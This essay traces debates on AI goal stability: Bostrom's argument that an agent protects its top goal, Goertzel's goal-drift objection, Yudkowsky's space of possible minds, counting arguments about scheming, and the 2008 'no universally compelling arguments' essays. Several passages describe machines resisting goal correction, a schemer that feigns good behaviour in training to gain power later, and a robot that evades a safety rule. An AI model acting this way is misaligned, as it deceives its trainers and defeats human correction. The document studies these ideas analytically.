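In a mailing-list post of January 1997, *Superintelligences' motivation*, Bostrom (1997) had already given part of the reason why a machine would not correct a bad goal. He imagined an "autopotent" machine, one that understands its own workings well and has full power to rewire itself. If it works on a physics problem only for a reward of pleasure, it will skip the physics and turn on the pleasure directly. But if its final goal is to solve the problem, it has no reason to make itself feel pleased, or even to make itself believe that it has succeeded, because it knows that the problem would still be unsolved.

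A few days later, the economist Robin Hanson (1997) suggested as an alternative that the machine could want to do what it is told and also want to keep wanting this, an idea he found in Minsky's *The Society of Mind*. Hanson's proposal makes stability an additional goal, but in 2003 Bostrom argued that a machine would not need such a goal.

Suppose that an agent's top goal is X, and it could turn itself into an agent that wants Y. It has to choose now, while it still wants X, so it compares the two futures by how much X each would bring:

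$$\text{keep the goal if}\quad E[X \mid \text{keep}] > E[X \mid \text{switch}]$$

An agent that switches from wanting X to wanting Y will put its effort into Y, so the switch normally brings less X. Suppose the paperclip machine expects to make a billion paperclips if it stays as it is, but a thousand paperclips and a billion staples if it lets someone turn it into a staple machine. Its present goal counts only paperclips, so it compares a billion with a thousand. A more intelligent machine would estimate these numbers better, but it would still have no reason to count the staples.

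Bostrom's argument supports the no-correction claim and counters Yudkowsky's belief in the 1990s that nothing inside a self-improving mind would make it keep an arbitrary goal. In *Re: stability of goals*, an August 1999 post, Yudkowsky added that forcing a particular goal on a system takes special-purpose code, which makes the system less stable. He thought any rational system would arrive at the true goals just as it would arrive at the speed of light. On Bostrom's argument, an arbitrary goal needs no special code to protect it, because the machine uses that goal to judge every proposed change to itself, including a change that would remove the goal.

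A machine that wants paperclips could sometimes get more of them by giving up that goal. For example, if someone reliably promised it ten billion paperclips on condition that it first stopped wanting them, it should accept. Bostrom therefore wrote only that changing one's own top goal will "generally" be irrational.

Bostrom meant the argument as reassurance that a superintelligence that starts out friendly will stay friendly, or at least will not deliberately get rid of its friendliness. He called the point elementary, because someone who plans to become a person who wants to hurt you is not your friend. The same reasoning applies to a machine whose goal is to make paperclips, which explains why it would resist any attempt to change that goal.

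Yudkowsky had given a similar answer in 2001. The list of questions at the end of *Creating Friendly AI* includes how to keep a self-modifying AI from modifying its goals. "You don't!" Yudkowsky replies, since once the AI stops wanting to be friendly, its makers have already lost. He says they should build one that sees bad changes as undesirable. He then asks why Gandhi, who had free will, didn't choose to be evil. His answer is that Gandhi could have, but he cared about people and would have hurt them by becoming evil. Yudkowsky denies that this is circular, because an agent needs a reason to change its philosophy and judges reasons by the philosophy it already has.

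He did not want to freeze the AI's goals, though. He wrote that his own philosophy changed and improved while remaining altruistic, and he hoped an AI's would do the same. He described the whole book as, in a way, an attempt to answer the separate question of whether people could know in advance that the AI's philosophy would stay friendly as it developed.

The Gandhi example doesn't fit Bostrom's version of the argument well, because Bostrom said the argument need not apply to humans. People have competing drives that vary with their circumstances, and they may not have a top goal. A man who wants both to smoke and to lose the craving has no single goal by which to judge the change. Bostrom limited his argument to a superintelligence with "a definite, declarative goal-structure with a clearly identified top goal". He considered this a good reason to build a superintelligence with that structure.

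That advice has a drawback he did not discuss. A structure that preserves a friendly goal would also preserve a mistaken one. Designers who are unsure of their work might prefer a machine whose goals are easier to change, even at the risk of losing good ones. Bostrom's proposal to let the machine work out what people meant would help a little. If its top goal is to do what they really meant, it can revise its idea of what that is without changing the goal. But if the designers define "what people really meant" badly, the machine will resist changes to that definition.

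### Goertzel's objection

In January 2002, the programmer Wei Dai suggested on a mailing list that superintelligences would quickly settle on long-term goals and keep them. He argued that humans and their societies change because people die, try ideas that don't work and learn surprising things about reality, and he presumed that superintelligences would not have these problems. Clements (2002) objected in *Stablity of SIs* that people had no way to predict what such minds would do.

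Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who was designing a system called Novamente, worked the doubt out in more detail. He was a friendly critic, and his praise for *Creating Friendly AI* appears at the front of it. Goertzel (2002), in *Novamente goal system*, a post of March 2002, accepted that an AI might rewrite itself with the aim of staying friendly. But it might make a small error that left it slightly worse at judging what is friendly. It would then use this poorer judgment to guide the next rewrite, and the errors could build up. If each rewrite preserved 99.9% of its accuracy, for example, then after a thousand rewrites only 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, would be left. (The figures are invented, and real errors might partly cancel out, or the AI might catch them.)

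Bostrom's argument covers only deliberate changes, so it does not rule out an AI's goal of friendliness becoming distorted over successive versions. No version would decide to abandon friendliness. Each would protect the goal as it understood it, but the later versions would be protecting a distorted one.

Goertzel also considered giving the AI a second goal of never letting its concept of friendliness change much, which resembles Hanson's 1997 suggestion. He thought this would be very hard to ensure, because each concept in a mind gets its meaning from the others. The part of the program labeled "friendliness" could stay the same while everything it referred to changed. He thought constant contact with friendly humans might be the only way to keep the AI's concept close to the human one, just as people in the same culture keep each other's concepts aligned. He did not guarantee that this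 would work.

In May Goertzel compared the problem to weather forecasting. People had trusted plausible arguments about the stability of weather systems until Edward Lorenz's work on chaos became well known in the 1970s. Goertzel expected arguments about AI goals to be no more reliable, and he thought the real study of goal stability would begin only when there were AIs of about chimpanzee intelligence to experiment with. Yudkowsky quoted this in his reply, *Re: supergoal stability*, and rejected the comparison. He wrote that a friendly AI would be making choices, and that anyone who saw its self-improvement as random drift was overlooking the forces that made it more than that. If an observer saw the finished AI as only a complex nonlinear system, he argued, its makers had "screwed up the job completely".

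Yudkowsky was right that chaotic surroundings do not make every outcome unpredictable. Nobody can forecast the winds over the Atlantic a month ahead, but a flight booked for that day will very probably land at the right airport, because the pilots keep correcting its course. This works only if the winds don't change where the pilots are trying to go. In March, Goertzel had worried that rewriting might change the AI's goal, which corresponds to the destination in this example. In his reply, Yudkowsky describes what a successful design would look like but gives no evidence that anyone could build it.

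In an essay that same month, Goertzel (2002) wrote that nobody had a scientific or mathematical framework for estimating how likely an AI's goals were to drift. He thought drift was extremely likely, while Yudkowsky apparently thought it fairly unlikely. One of his reasons was that minds naturally put their most abstract values at the top and derive the concrete ones from them. He thought being good to humans was too concrete for the top, so he expected self-modification to overturn any system that had it there. He would start with more abstract values, such as creating new patterns and preserving valuable old ones, and teach the AI to value life and happiness through experience. He admitted that his theory of how minds are organized was only a hypothesis.

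Yudkowsky (2002), in *Ben's Thoughts on AI Morality*, answered that goals tend to involve moderately abstract concepts that a person can still picture. He saw "no great difficulty" in keeping even very abstract goals stable, as long as the AI knew how they related to concrete things and kept getting feedback, even if only from a programmer pressing a yes/no button. In practice this is close to Goertzel's idea of constant human contact, since both rely on people continuing to correct the AI. Such correction helps only as long as the AI accepts it.

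If Goertzel was right, people would have less reason to trust that a friendly superintelligence would stay friendly. But he did not expect drift to make a badly designed one good. He wrote that human cultures have very different moral codes despite sharing the same biology, so it would be "bizarre and foolish" to expect an AI's morality to be close to a human one. In a blog post, Goertzel (2008) wrote that his new paper on goal drift "certainly didn't answer the question", and Goertzel (2024), in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, was still looking for designs that could rewrite themselves thoroughly while preserving certain critical features.

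### "With great care, as soon as possible"

Bostrom concluded in 2003 that the best way to make a superintelligence beneficial was to give it philanthropic values, with friendliness as its top goal. He thought all humans, and probably many other sentient creatures, should get a significant share of its help. If the benefits were vast enough, even a tiny share would guarantee someone a very long and very good life, so the exact division might matter less than including everyone.

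Bostrom still wanted superintelligence early. He thought somebody would probably build it eventually, so humanity would have to take the risk anyway. A friendly superintelligence could then protect people from other dangers, especially weapons made with advanced nanotechnology. If nanotechnology came first, people would have to survive it without that help and then face superintelligence as well. The overall risk, he wrote, seemed lowest if people built superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". He had made a similar argument in *Existential Risks*. The young Yudkowsky had also wanted superintelligence soon, but he had expected the machine to find the right goals by itself.

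Care takes time, however, and Bostrom did not say how much delay it would justify. Let *s* be the chance that superintelligence destroys humanity and *n* the chance that nanotechnology does. If superintelligence comes first and, when it goes well, removes the danger from nanotechnology completely, humanity survives with probability 1 − *s*. If nanotechnology comes first, the probability is

$$(1-n)(1-s')$$

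where *s′* is the risk from superintelligence after the delay. Suppose, purely for illustration, that *s* is 20% and *n* is 10%. If the delay makes superintelligence no safer, the chance of survival is 80% with superintelligence first and 72% with nanotechnology first, as Bostrom's argument implies. But if designers use the extra years to halve the risk from superintelligence to 10%, waiting gives 81%.

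## 2006 to 2008: the argument from the number of possible minds

In 2003 Bostrom said that a superintelligence devoted to paperclips was possible, but gave no argument. Yudkowsky offered one between 2006 and 2008, arguing that there are so many possible minds that almost any consistent combination of traits will belong to at least one of them.

The idea of a space of possible minds is older and first served another purpose. Aaron Sloman, a British philosopher and computer scientist, published *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds* in 1984 (quoted at length in Philip Ball's *The Book of Minds*, 2022). Sloman wanted researchers to stop looking for a single boundary between things that have minds and things that don't. Adults differ from infants, and people from chimpanzees and mice. Even two identical computers behave differently if they run different programs. He proposed listing what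 each kind of system can do, such as recognizing a face or appreciating a poem, then working out which mechanisms make those abilities possible. Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, calls these two steps the descriptive and exploratory levels of the project.

Sloman expected to find "a very richly structured space", with gaps and many extremes, and thermostats among the simplest cases. He later wrote, in *An Alternative to Working on Machine Consciousness*, that people who discuss consciousness should study many kinds of minds, not just those of human adults. The AI researcher Murray Shanahan took up the phrase for a similar purpose in *The Space of Possible Minds* (2018), where he asked how consciousness is distributed through the space. Yudkowsky's argument relies on the size of the space rather than the structure that interested Sloman.

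### A map with humans as a dot

Yudkowsky (2006) described his map of possible minds in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter he circulated as a draft that August. It was published in 2008 in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book that Bostrom edited with Milan Ćirković. In one corner of the map, a tiny circle containing all humans lies inside a slightly larger one containing all biological life. The rest of the map is "minds-in-general". The whole map lies within a still larger space of optimization processes, which also includes natural selection because it produces complicated machinery, though it has no mind.

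He had a biological reason for drawing humans so close together. If a useful organ needs ten genes, and each gene is found in half the population, only (1/2)¹⁰ of the population, or 1 in 1,024, has all ten. A gene that is useless without the other nine gives its owner little advantage until the others are common. Complex machinery can therefore evolve in a sexually reproducing species only if practically every member ends up with it. One robin may have smoother feathers than another, but both have wings. Likewise, humans share one basic brain design, so people can usually predict each other by imagining themselves in the other person's place.

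People keep doing this when it no longer works. Yudkowsky cites a 1996 experiment by Barrett and Keil. The subjects firmly believed that God could be in many places at once, but when they retold stories about God, they put him in one place, doing one thing at a time. Other subjects read the same stories with God replaced by a superintelligent computer that had sensors over every square centimeter of the earth, and they made the same mistake somewhat less often.

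Yudkowsky's other example was the old magazine covers on which a giant insect from space carries off a woman in a torn dress. If asked why an insect would want her, the artist might answer that advanced aliens would come to see that soft skin is nicer than a hard shell, and would re-engineer themselves to like it. Yudkowsky replied that the aliens might be able to change themselves this way, but an insect that likes shells has no reason to want to. The artist's answer closely resembles Yudkowsky's belief in 1998 that a self-improving AI would discard arbitrary goals for better ones.

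In a blog post of June 25, 2008, *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, Yudkowsky redrew the map of possible minds. The human dot lay inside an ellipse of transhuman minds, which are smarter than humans but still recognizably people. Around that lay the posthuman minds, which include anything a transhuman might grow into, and beyond them lay all other possible minds. He wrote that two AI designs might have less in common than a person has with a petunia. People and petunias at least share ATP synthase, a molecular machine that has barely changed in two billion years because so many other parts of the cell depend on it.

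Phil Goetz, a reader, called this reasoning invalid. He argued that ATP synthase is a building block, like a Lego brick, and that very different things can contain the same brick. By the same logic, he wrote, *Hamlet* would have more in common with an English restaurant menu than with a foreign play, because *Hamlet* and the menu both contain the word "the". But he accepted the broader point that the space of possible minds is very large.

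Yudkowsky concluded that "AI" does not name a natural kind, and compared it to a word for everything that isn't a duck. On this view, the question of what AIs will want has no general answer. Arbital's *Mind design space is wide* later put it another way, saying that people picture AIs as a strange tribe across the river and ask about its customs, when the answers to most such questions depend on the AI's design.

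This warning applies to pessimists too. In the 2006 chapter, Yudkowsky mocked the argument that a superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities, so the future will be full of giant cheesecakes. The argument leaves out whether the superintelligence would want to. He found the same gap in the argument that an AI could wipe out humanity, so nobody should build one. He also objected to the claim that a friendly AI is impossible, because it is a claim about every possible mind, and some humans are nice and wish they were nicer. The map is an argument against any confident prediction about all AIs, so it doesn't support the default claim, that a carelessly built superintelligence would probably have bad goals.

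The boundary of the space of possible minds was vague. Yudkowsky suggested that AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, might count as an optimization process and not as a mind, because it was "awfully stupid" for something so powerful and couldn't recognize itself in a mirror. In the comments, Shane Legg asked for a proof and said that intuitions about AIXI are often wrong. Another reader complained that the post never defined "mind". Without a definition, anyone can protect a claim about all minds by refusing to call the exceptions minds, and Yudkowsky ended the post by saying he had seen people try this.

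### Two to the trillionth power

The 2008 post also estimates the size of the space, limited to minds that can be specified in a trillion bits (about 125 gigabytes) or less. There are roughly 2 to the trillionth power strings of that length, a number with about 301 billion digits. Yudkowsky wrote that a claim about all these minds has "two to the trillionth power chances to be falsified", and that a claim that at least one of them has some property has just as many chances to be true. So nobody should be quick to say that all minds do something, or that none do.

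These statements are equivalent, because "all minds are kind" is false exactly when "some mind is unkind" is true. The number is an upper limit on how many minds are possible, since most strings of bits don't describe a mind.

The argument is easier to examine with 10 bits, which give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 designs. Pretend that every one is a mind, and that each has a probability *q* of being unkind, independently of the others. The probability that all of them are kind is

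$$P(\text{all kind}) = (1-q)^{1024}$$

If *q* is 1%, this comes to about 1 in 29,500. If *q* is 0.1%, it is 36%. With a trillion bits, at least one unkind mind would be practically certain even if *q* were one in a trillion trillion.

But the formula assumes that the designs are independent trials, and they aren't. Suppose that three of the ten bits determine how the mind works and the other seven only set the color of its case. There are then eight minds, each in 128 colors. With *q* at 1%, the probability that all eight are kind is 0.99⁸, or about 92%. Yampolskiy's proof that there are infinitely many minds shows how easy it is to inflate the count. He takes one mind with a favorite number, copies it repeatedly, and adds 1 to the number each time. He gets the same result by making each copy a nanosecond slower than the last. Those copies are distinct minds by his definition, but they would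 hardly count as new tests of whether all minds are kind.

Months after the post appeared, a reader pointed out that a single fact can sometimes settle a generalization about every possible mind. For example, no mind of a trillion bits can tell, for every possible computer program, whether the program will eventually stop. Mathematicians proved this long ago, so the generalization holds despite having 2 to the trillionth power chances to fail. The reader conceded that this limit applies to everything, not just minds, but thought there might be more informative examples. Yudkowsky had allowed for such cases, because he claimed only that for almost any "logically consistent" property, some mind has it.

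That qualification leaves the hardest part of the possibility claim unproved. People who deny that a superintelligence could want only paperclips usually think the combination is somehow incoherent. Yudkowsky himself thought in 1997 that any mind able to work out what is right would do it. If that were true, searching through more designs would no more produce a counterexample than drawing more triangles would produce one with four sides. To show that great intelligence and a given goal are compatible, someone has to describe a machine that has both. The planner with a replaceable ranking is a small-scale example. Once there is such a machine, the number of possible minds adds almost nothing to the argument, because one working example is enough.

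The relevant designs are also much fewer than the total, because the possibility claim is about superintelligences. If only 8 of the 1,024 designs are highly intelligent, only those 8 could disprove "all highly intelligent minds are kind". Those 8 may also resemble each other in ways that the rest don't, because being intelligent requires it. A later commenter objected to the post on these grounds. He wrote that all powerful minds have to approximate the same theory of rational decisions, and that he expected curiosity, altruism and a belief in equality to be common among them too. When another reader asked why, he answered that social animals do better by cooperating because they meet repeatedly, and that a mind that sees how arbitrary its preferences are should become more egalitarian.

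He admitted he was writing off the top of his head. His argument about cooperation is plausible for creatures that live among rough equals, but a machine far stronger than everyone else has less to gain from cooperating. His argument about arbitrary preferences applies only to a mind that objects to having them, and a paperclip machine would not care unless that affected the number of paperclips. Curiosity is his strongest example, since learning about the world helps with almost any goal. But for the same reason, a machine could have curiosity as an instrumental goal and still want only paperclips.

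### Which minds people could build

Even if a paperclip machine is possible, people might never build one. One of the first readers of the 2008 post asked whether Yudkowsky thought human origins could produce every possible artificial intelligence. LessWrong readers returned to the question in June 2012, when MinibearRex (2012) reopened the post for discussion in *[SEQ RERUN] The Design Space of Minds in General*. One of them, stcredzero, pointed out that a few tens of thousands of researchers could produce only a limited set of AIs in the near future, though their designs might still be spread across much of the space of possible minds. Another, Maelin, thought the minds people could make must include human minds, since people already make those easily and often by accident, but had no good argument about how closely the rest would resemble minds that evolution could produce.

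In the same discussion, a reader called Shmi used the map to respond to people who worry that a future AI will simulate people in order to torture them. Shmi argued that torture is a tiny part of the space of possible programs, so there was no reason to single it out for worry. A reader named wedrifid answered that its share of the space has almost nothing to do with the odds, because such an AI "isn't the sort of thing that is just randomly selected". Somebody might build one on purpose, or might make a small mistake while trying to build a friendly AI.

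That reply works equally well against pessimists who point out that friendly minds are a speck. The probability of ending up with a good design is

$$P(\text{good}) = \sum_{d \,\in\, \text{good}} p(d)$$

where *p(d)* is the probability that builders arrive at design *d*. Suppose that 4 of the 1,024 designs are good. If builders picked a design blindly, they would have a 0.4% chance of getting a good one. If only 16 designs were within their reach and all 4 good ones were among them, a blind pick would succeed 25% of the time. If none of the good ones were within reach, it would never succeed. The proportion of good designs on the map is 4 in 1,024 in all three cases.

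Readers also disagreed about which designs are easy to build. One, who had worked at the Singularity Institute for a year, thought that a true paperclip machine might be harder to build than a friendly AI, because its makers would have to give it a stable concept of a paperclip, whereas a friendly AI could look at the people who made it and learn what they value. Someone replied that a paperclip could be defined as ten centimeters of steel wire, one millimeter thick, bent in three places. Another suggested giving the AI a million paperclips, letting it find the 10,000 most alike, and counting anything similar enough as a paperclip. A third suggested trying to define people the same way to see who would be excluded.

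The commenter from the Singularity Institute eventually agreed that some machine that fills the universe with something worthless would be easier to build than a friendly one, though not one that makes paperclips specifically. This supports the default claim better than the number of possible minds does, because it concerns how hard each kind of machine is to build. But that difficulty depends on the method. Specifying a goal by hand is a different task from training a machine on examples, which is how developers build most recent AI systems.

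### Counting goals in trained networks

Yudkowsky's count was meant to discourage generalizations. A later argument, discussed in Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023), uses a count to predict what training will produce. A schemer is an AI that behaves well during training only so that it can gain power afterwards. An AI that wants paperclips, staples or happiness for all time might do this, since good behavior keeps it from being changed. An AI that behaves well for any other reason needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward. On this argument, "more" possible schemers than non-schemers do well in training, so other things equal, one should expect training to produce a schemer.

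Carlsmith separates a strict version of this argument from a looser one. The strict version is based on the assumption that training picks at random from all the models that perform well. The looser version is only that there are many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves real weight until somebody explains why training would avoid it. He relies more on the looser version, though he admits that it is "not especially principled".

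The best-known criticism comes from Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They apply the same reasoning to a question with a known answer, which is whether neural networks can learn to add. There are 100 million pairs of four-digit numbers (counting 0000) and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of ways to assign an answer to every pair is

$$19{,}999^{100{,}000{,}000} \approx 10^{430{,}100{,}828}$$

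Researchers trained a network on 992 of these problems. About 10^430,096,561 of the assignments get all 992 right. Almost all of those give nonsense on the remaining problems, where one picked at random would get about 1 in 20,000 right. Such networks learn to answer problems they have not seen, although the counting argument implies that this one should have memorized the examples and learned nothing else.

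Belrose and Pope cite an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues to show that networks can represent the bad solutions, which a defender might doubt. The experimenters deliberately rewarded networks for doing badly on examples outside the training set. The resulting networks were nearly perfect on the training data and no better than chance on new data. Their internal settings were often quite close to those of the networks that ordinary training finds. Ordinary training passed through a region with many bad solutions and ended at a solution that was right 98.5% of the time.

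They argue that it is a mistake to treat outcomes as equally likely just because nobody knows which to expect. Each face of a die comes up equally often because people make dice that way. A falling die can take any orientation in the air, but it practically never comes to rest on a corner. If not knowing made outcomes equally likely, dividing them into "it happens" and "it doesn't" would give everything a 50% chance.

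The counting argument might still work for goals, though not for behavior, if an AI stores its goal in one place and has a general engine that pursues whatever goal is stored there. The greenhouse program has this structure. Belrose and Pope doubt that training will produce it, since an engine that can serve any goal has to keep a lot of information that is useless for the present one. They think a trained AI has a collection of habits, which people summarize with the word "goal".

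Their example is a hypothetical hospital system that asks a language model for many plans and picks the one that a second program rates least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. The system has an explicit objective and searches for the best score. If it searched through more and more plans, they would expect it to find ones that exploit flaws in the rating, such as having the staff clean the operating room forever and never operate, but not to blackmail the hospital into canceling all surgery. Patients would go without surgery either way, so the example is reassuring only about deliberate plots.

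If Belrose and Pope are right, the greenhouse program is a poor guide to what training produces, though it is still evidence that a machine can have a replaceable goal. Yudkowsky had raised a similar doubt in 2006, when he called the division between capability and motive "a useful slice but an anthropomorphic one" and preferred to describe a system by the outcomes it reliably brings about. If a friend drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city, he can't predict the turns, but he can predict that they will reach the airport. This kind of description requires the system to keep steering toward the same outcome when circumstances change, but not to store a goal in one place. Belrose and Pope doubt that a trained AI must steer this consistently.

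### What a better count would predict

Several readers of *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, including the alignment researchers Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth, replied that the example about addition counts the wrong things. Training adjusts a network's internal settings, and simple rules correspond to many more settings than complicated ones do. Suppose that a network has 10 bits of settings and a rule uses up *k* of them. The other 10 − *k* bits can take any value, so the rule's share of all the settings is

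$$\frac{2^{10-k}}{2^{10}} = 2^{-k}$$

Of the 1,024 settings of 10 bits, 128 produce a rule that needs 3 bits, and only one produces a rule that needs all 10. Legg and Hutter weighted environments the same way. Addition is a much shorter rule than a table of random answers, so this count predicts that networks will learn to add.

It's less clear what the better count predicts about goals. One reader argued that it still favors bad ones. Specifying helpfulness takes some bits, but it takes very few to specify an AI that pursues whatever happens to be in a certain part of its memory. The contents would be random, and most random goals are bad. A skeptical reader asked what the counting added if simplicity alone determined the prediction. If a biased coin comes up heads 600 times in 1,000 flips, nearly every guess about its bias is wrong, but anyone who looks at the flips can be confident that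 the chance of heads is close to 60%.

The skeptic also brought up an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, who trained an AI to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the AI learned to go right and ignore the coin. When the researchers moved the coin to random places in a couple of percent of the training games, the AI learned to go for the coin. Astronomically many strange rules would also have fit those games, but training didn't find one of them. The first result shows a system learning the wrong goal, and the second suggests that slightly more varied data can fix this, at least in a simple game.

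The reader who had defended the count answered that scheming is a special case. The game-playing AI couldn't deceive anyone, he said, but a system that understands it is in training and wants to get through unchanged will give the right answers whatever its goal is, so more training data of the same kind can't separate good goals from bad ones. He conceded that if such scheming is ruled out for other reasons, counting arguments provide "negligible evidence" of doom. He also conceded that deception is somewhat less likely because it takes extra computation to keep track of both the truth and the story. So the disagreement is largely about what an AI would already want by the time it could deceive its trainers.

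*Counting arguments in AI safety*, an online essay from May 2026, compared the problem to Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random line joining two points on a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in that circle. The probability is 1/3 if the two end points are chosen at random, 1/2 if the line is drawn at a right angle through a random point on a radius, and 1/4 if the line's midpoint is chosen at random from inside the circle. The question has no single answer until someone specifies how the line is chosen, and the essay argues that the same is true of the chance that a random superintelligence is friendly.

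A critic replied that nearly every reasonable way of dividing up the possible goals gives friendly ones a tiny share, so the choice of division matters little. The author called this "a counting argument about counting arguments" and added that a superintelligence devoted to building anime cat-girls is unlikely, given what people know about economic pressures and the culture of AI companies. That judgment relies on knowledge of how people build AI, which the author wants people to use instead of counting. The critic then asked whether, without such knowledge, the author would give even odds to the cat-girl superintelligence. The author answered that someone so ignorant of the process that produces an AI shouldn't assign even odds either.

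The critic also gave figures that he said were the first that came to mind. A random superintelligent neural network might have a 1 in 10⁹⁹⁹⁹ chance of being friendly. He put the chance at perhaps 20% if the network started from a model trained on large amounts of human data, and perhaps 50% after further training. Getting from 1 in 10⁹⁹⁹⁹ to even odds takes about 33,000 bits of information, or roughly two pages of plain text, and the training data contain vastly more. The rarity of friendly goals is therefore a small obstacle if the data distinguish them from other goals, but an almost insurmountable one if every kind of AI would respond to the data in the same way.

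Gyges's *Counting Arguments and AI* and the 2026 essay both use examples from biology against the counting argument. Gyges compares it to an argument that creationists make about evolution. They count the possible sequences of amino acids in a protein, note that hardly any of them do anything useful, and conclude that useful proteins could not have come about by chance. The 2026 essay adds that among all the DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, only a tiny fraction would produce one with legs. Yet mice and many other animals have legs, because natural selection doesn't pick sequences at random. But legs helped animals only if they worked, whereas an AI that merely acts as if it cares about people could do just as well in training as one that does care. We can't tell which of the two training will favor by counting possible minds.

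## 2008: the argument that no reasoning persuades every possible mind

The variety of possible minds does not show which ones people will build, but Yudkowsky also used it to argue that no line of reasoning, about morality or anything else, would persuade every possible mind. He made this argument in four essays from June to August 2008. He was arguing against a hope he had held himself in 1996, that a sufficiently intelligent AI, left free to think, would work out what is right and then do it.

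### No ghost behind the program

In *Ghosts in the Machine*, Yudkowsky answered an objection he often heard to Friendly AI, his term for AI that benefits humans and does not harm them. People told him that an AI able to change its own source code would simply remove any constraints its programmers had put there. Yudkowsky replied that "the program is the AI." An AI decides things by running its program, so a decision to delete part of the program has to come from the program too. He thought people were picturing a ghost inside the computer that reads the instructions and decides whether it likes them, and he wrote that no such ghost exists.

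One of Yudkowsky's examples is a student whose program printed the total price of some apples and carrots before calculating it, so it kept printing zeros. The student thought the computer should put the steps in the right order, since the right solution was logical. A reader replied that the order of those steps wouldn't matter in a functional programming language, so the student's expectation was reasonable. This supports Yudkowsky's point, because such languages work that way only if somebody designs them to. Similarly, an AI could look over its goals and throw out the bad ones if its designers had given it a way to do so and a standard for "bad". Yudkowsky mentioned the idea of an AI that reviews its own code and hands it back to the programmers if something is wrong.

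He did not mean that programmers have to foresee everything an AI does. Deep Blue found better chess moves than its programmers could have, but every move followed from their code and the position on the board.

The essay also doesn't show that constraints will hold. One reader imagined a robot with a rule against using much force whenever it sees a human. The robot has to push something heavy, so it adjusts its vision until it no longer recognizes the person standing nearby. It is still following its programming, because the programmers gave it a goal and then added a rule that the goal gives it a reason to get around. Yudkowsky advised against building a selfish AI with a separate conscience to restrain it: "You just build the conscience, and that is the AI."

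### The little gray man

On June 26, the day after he posted his map of possible minds, Yudkowsky published *No Universally Compelling Arguments*. He suggested that for any argument, however convincing, at least one possible mind would not accept it. The number of possible minds doesn't prove this, but he also gave a physical reason. Suppose a mind accepts an argument when a certain transistor outputs +3 volts. Someone could build a nearly identical mind with a trapdoor under the transistor, and at that moment a "little gray man" would climb out and set the output to −3 volts. For the argument to persuade this mind too, something nobody had built into it would have to stop him. Yudkowsky concluded that "compulsion is not a property of arguments" but of the minds that consider them.

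He thought this was true of science as well as ethics. Someone draws four red balls and one white one from a barrel. Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary ball of each color to the count, puts the chance that the next ball is red at

$$\frac{4+1}{5+2} = \frac{5}{7}$$

Another mind could follow the laws of probability just as strictly and arrive at 2/7, because it started with a different belief about the barrel. It might believe, for instance, that the barrel originally held six balls of each color and that nobody puts any back, so two of the remaining seven would be red. Some philosophers worry that conclusions depend on starting assumptions in this way. They would like to remove all the assumptions until only a perfectly unbiased thinker is left, but Yudkowsky replied that this would leave a rock.

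Yudkowsky concluded that truth can't depend on an argument that persuades everybody, not that truth is a matter of opinion. But the gray man example isn't enough to prove the no-correction claim. A mind that rejects a proof in arithmetic for no reason will make mistakes in arithmetic and do worse at everything that relies on it. All highly intelligent minds might therefore accept the same arithmetic, even though some possible minds don't. Someone who expects every superintelligence to discover morality can reply that they never meant to include defective minds. To answer that, he needed an example of a mind that ignores a moral argument without reasoning any worse.

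### A tortoise and a toddler

He provided one a few days later in *Created Already In Motion*, which starts from Lewis Carroll's 1895 dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*. In the dialogue, Achilles tries to get a tortoise to accept a short proof. The tortoise agrees that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing, but it does not conclude that the sides are equal to each other. Achilles asks it to accept another premise, that if the first two are true, the conclusion must be true. The tortoise accepts this too and still doesn't draw the conclusion, so Achilles has to keep adding premises and never finishes.

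In Yudkowsky's view, the tortoise lacks a process that adds the conclusion to its beliefs once it holds the premises, and no further premise can supply that process. He then applied the same idea to action, using the made-up word "fuzzle". A mind might believe that if a toddler is on the train tracks, pulling the child off is fuzzle, and also that a toddler is on the tracks. It correctly concludes that pulling the toddler off is fuzzle, but does nothing unless it also has a process that carries out whatever it labels fuzzle. Persuading the mind that carrying out fuzzle actions is itself fuzzle doesn't help. Neither does proving that minds with the process are more fuzzle than minds without it, unless this mind already tends to rewrite itself to become more fuzzle.

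A reader named Ari objected that the process would need a second process to start it, and then a third. The reply was that such processes "don't say things; they do things". Another reader pointed out that nothing in the essay makes "fuzzle" mean "morally right". It could just mean "chosen", since a mind carries out everything it chooses to do. This makes the example useful, because a paperclip machine has such a process too, but its process acts on the label "leads to more paperclips". The machine can accept every premise and every step of a moral argument, then go back to making paperclips without reasoning any worse.

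Together with Bostrom's 2003 argument that an agent protects its goal, the essays give the following case for the no-correction claim:

1. Everything a machine does, including any change to its own goals, results from its program and from what happens to it.
2. A belief about what is right leads to action only if the machine has some process that acts on such beliefs.
3. Someone could build a highly intelligent machine that has no such process and chooses its actions by another standard, such as the number of paperclips.
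4. Better reasoning would give this machine more accurate beliefs, perhaps including every truth about right and wrong, but would not by itself add the process.
5. The machine could add the process by rewriting itself, but it would judge that change by the number of paperclips, and would normally reject it.
6. Becoming more intelligent therefore does not by itself replace a bad final goal with a good one.

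The first two steps are hard to dispute. Most serious critics attack the third, which is a version of the possibility claim. Even if the argument is sound, it doesn't show how many of the machines people actually build would lack the process. An AI that learned from human writing might pick up the habit of acting on moral conclusions, in which case better moral reasoning would improve its behavior.

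### The species that sorts pebbles

The last of the four essays, *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps*, is a parable that Yudkowsky posted on August 10. It describes a species that cares more than anything about sorting pebbles into heaps of the correct size. Its members agree that 23 and 29 are correct, but they can't say why. Long ago a great leader declared 91 correct, and it took centuries for educated opinion to turn against him. Later, two countries fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1,957, until a philosopher put a heap of 19 next to a heap of 103. Readers can work out that the correct sizes are the prime numbers, but the species has not. Heaps of 91 and 1,957 are incorrect because 91 is 7 × 13 and 1,957 is 19 × 103.

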